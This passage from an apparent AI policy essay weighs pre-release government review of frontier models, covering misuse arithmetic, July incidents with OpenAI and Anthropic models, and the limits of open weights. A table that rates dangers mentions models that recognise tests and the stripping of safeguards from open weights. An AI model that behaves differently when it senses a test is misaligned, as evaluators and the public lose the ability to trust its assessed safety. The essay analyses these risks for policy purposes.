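The best reply to these objections is that release greatly increases the number of people who might misuse a model. Suppose one person in a million would try to use it for a biological attack. The expected number of attackers would be 0.005 among 5,000 employees and 100 among 100 million customers. These figures are invented, but release would multiply the number of potential attackers by thousands under any similar assumptions. Employees are also easier to screen and watch than customers.

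The July incidents also strengthen the case for reviewing open weights. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what its models did. Both claims are plausible, though neither company has tested them by repeating the events. But anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, much as the two companies did in their tests. The review window is therefore the last chance to withhold this riskier version from the public.

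| Danger | Does a release window address it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers misusing a hosted model | Well | Reviewers can test the safeguards before the number of users jumps |
| Open weights with dangerous abilities | Well, if the home government can extend the wait | Nobody can recall the weights afterwards |
| Models that recognise a test | Partly | Records of ordinary use help, but foreign reviewers would see few of them |
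| Updates and new tools | Partly | Developers can report changes, but reviewers can't test them all |
| Open weights that others alter | Partly | Reviewers can remove the safeguards first, but can't foresee every later version |
| Accidents while testing a model that is later released | Partly | The report can reveal them, but only after the damage |
| Accidents with models that are never released | Not at all | No release means no review, though a later report on another model might mention them |
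| Use of unreleased models to build their successors | Not at all | The developer can carry on throughout the window |

A review before release would work well mainly for dangers that testers already know how to look for. Each government would have to deal with the last two dangers inside its own labs, through embedded evaluators, safety cases or waiting periods like Amodei's and Anthropic's. The other country would probably hear about a failure only through the incident channel.
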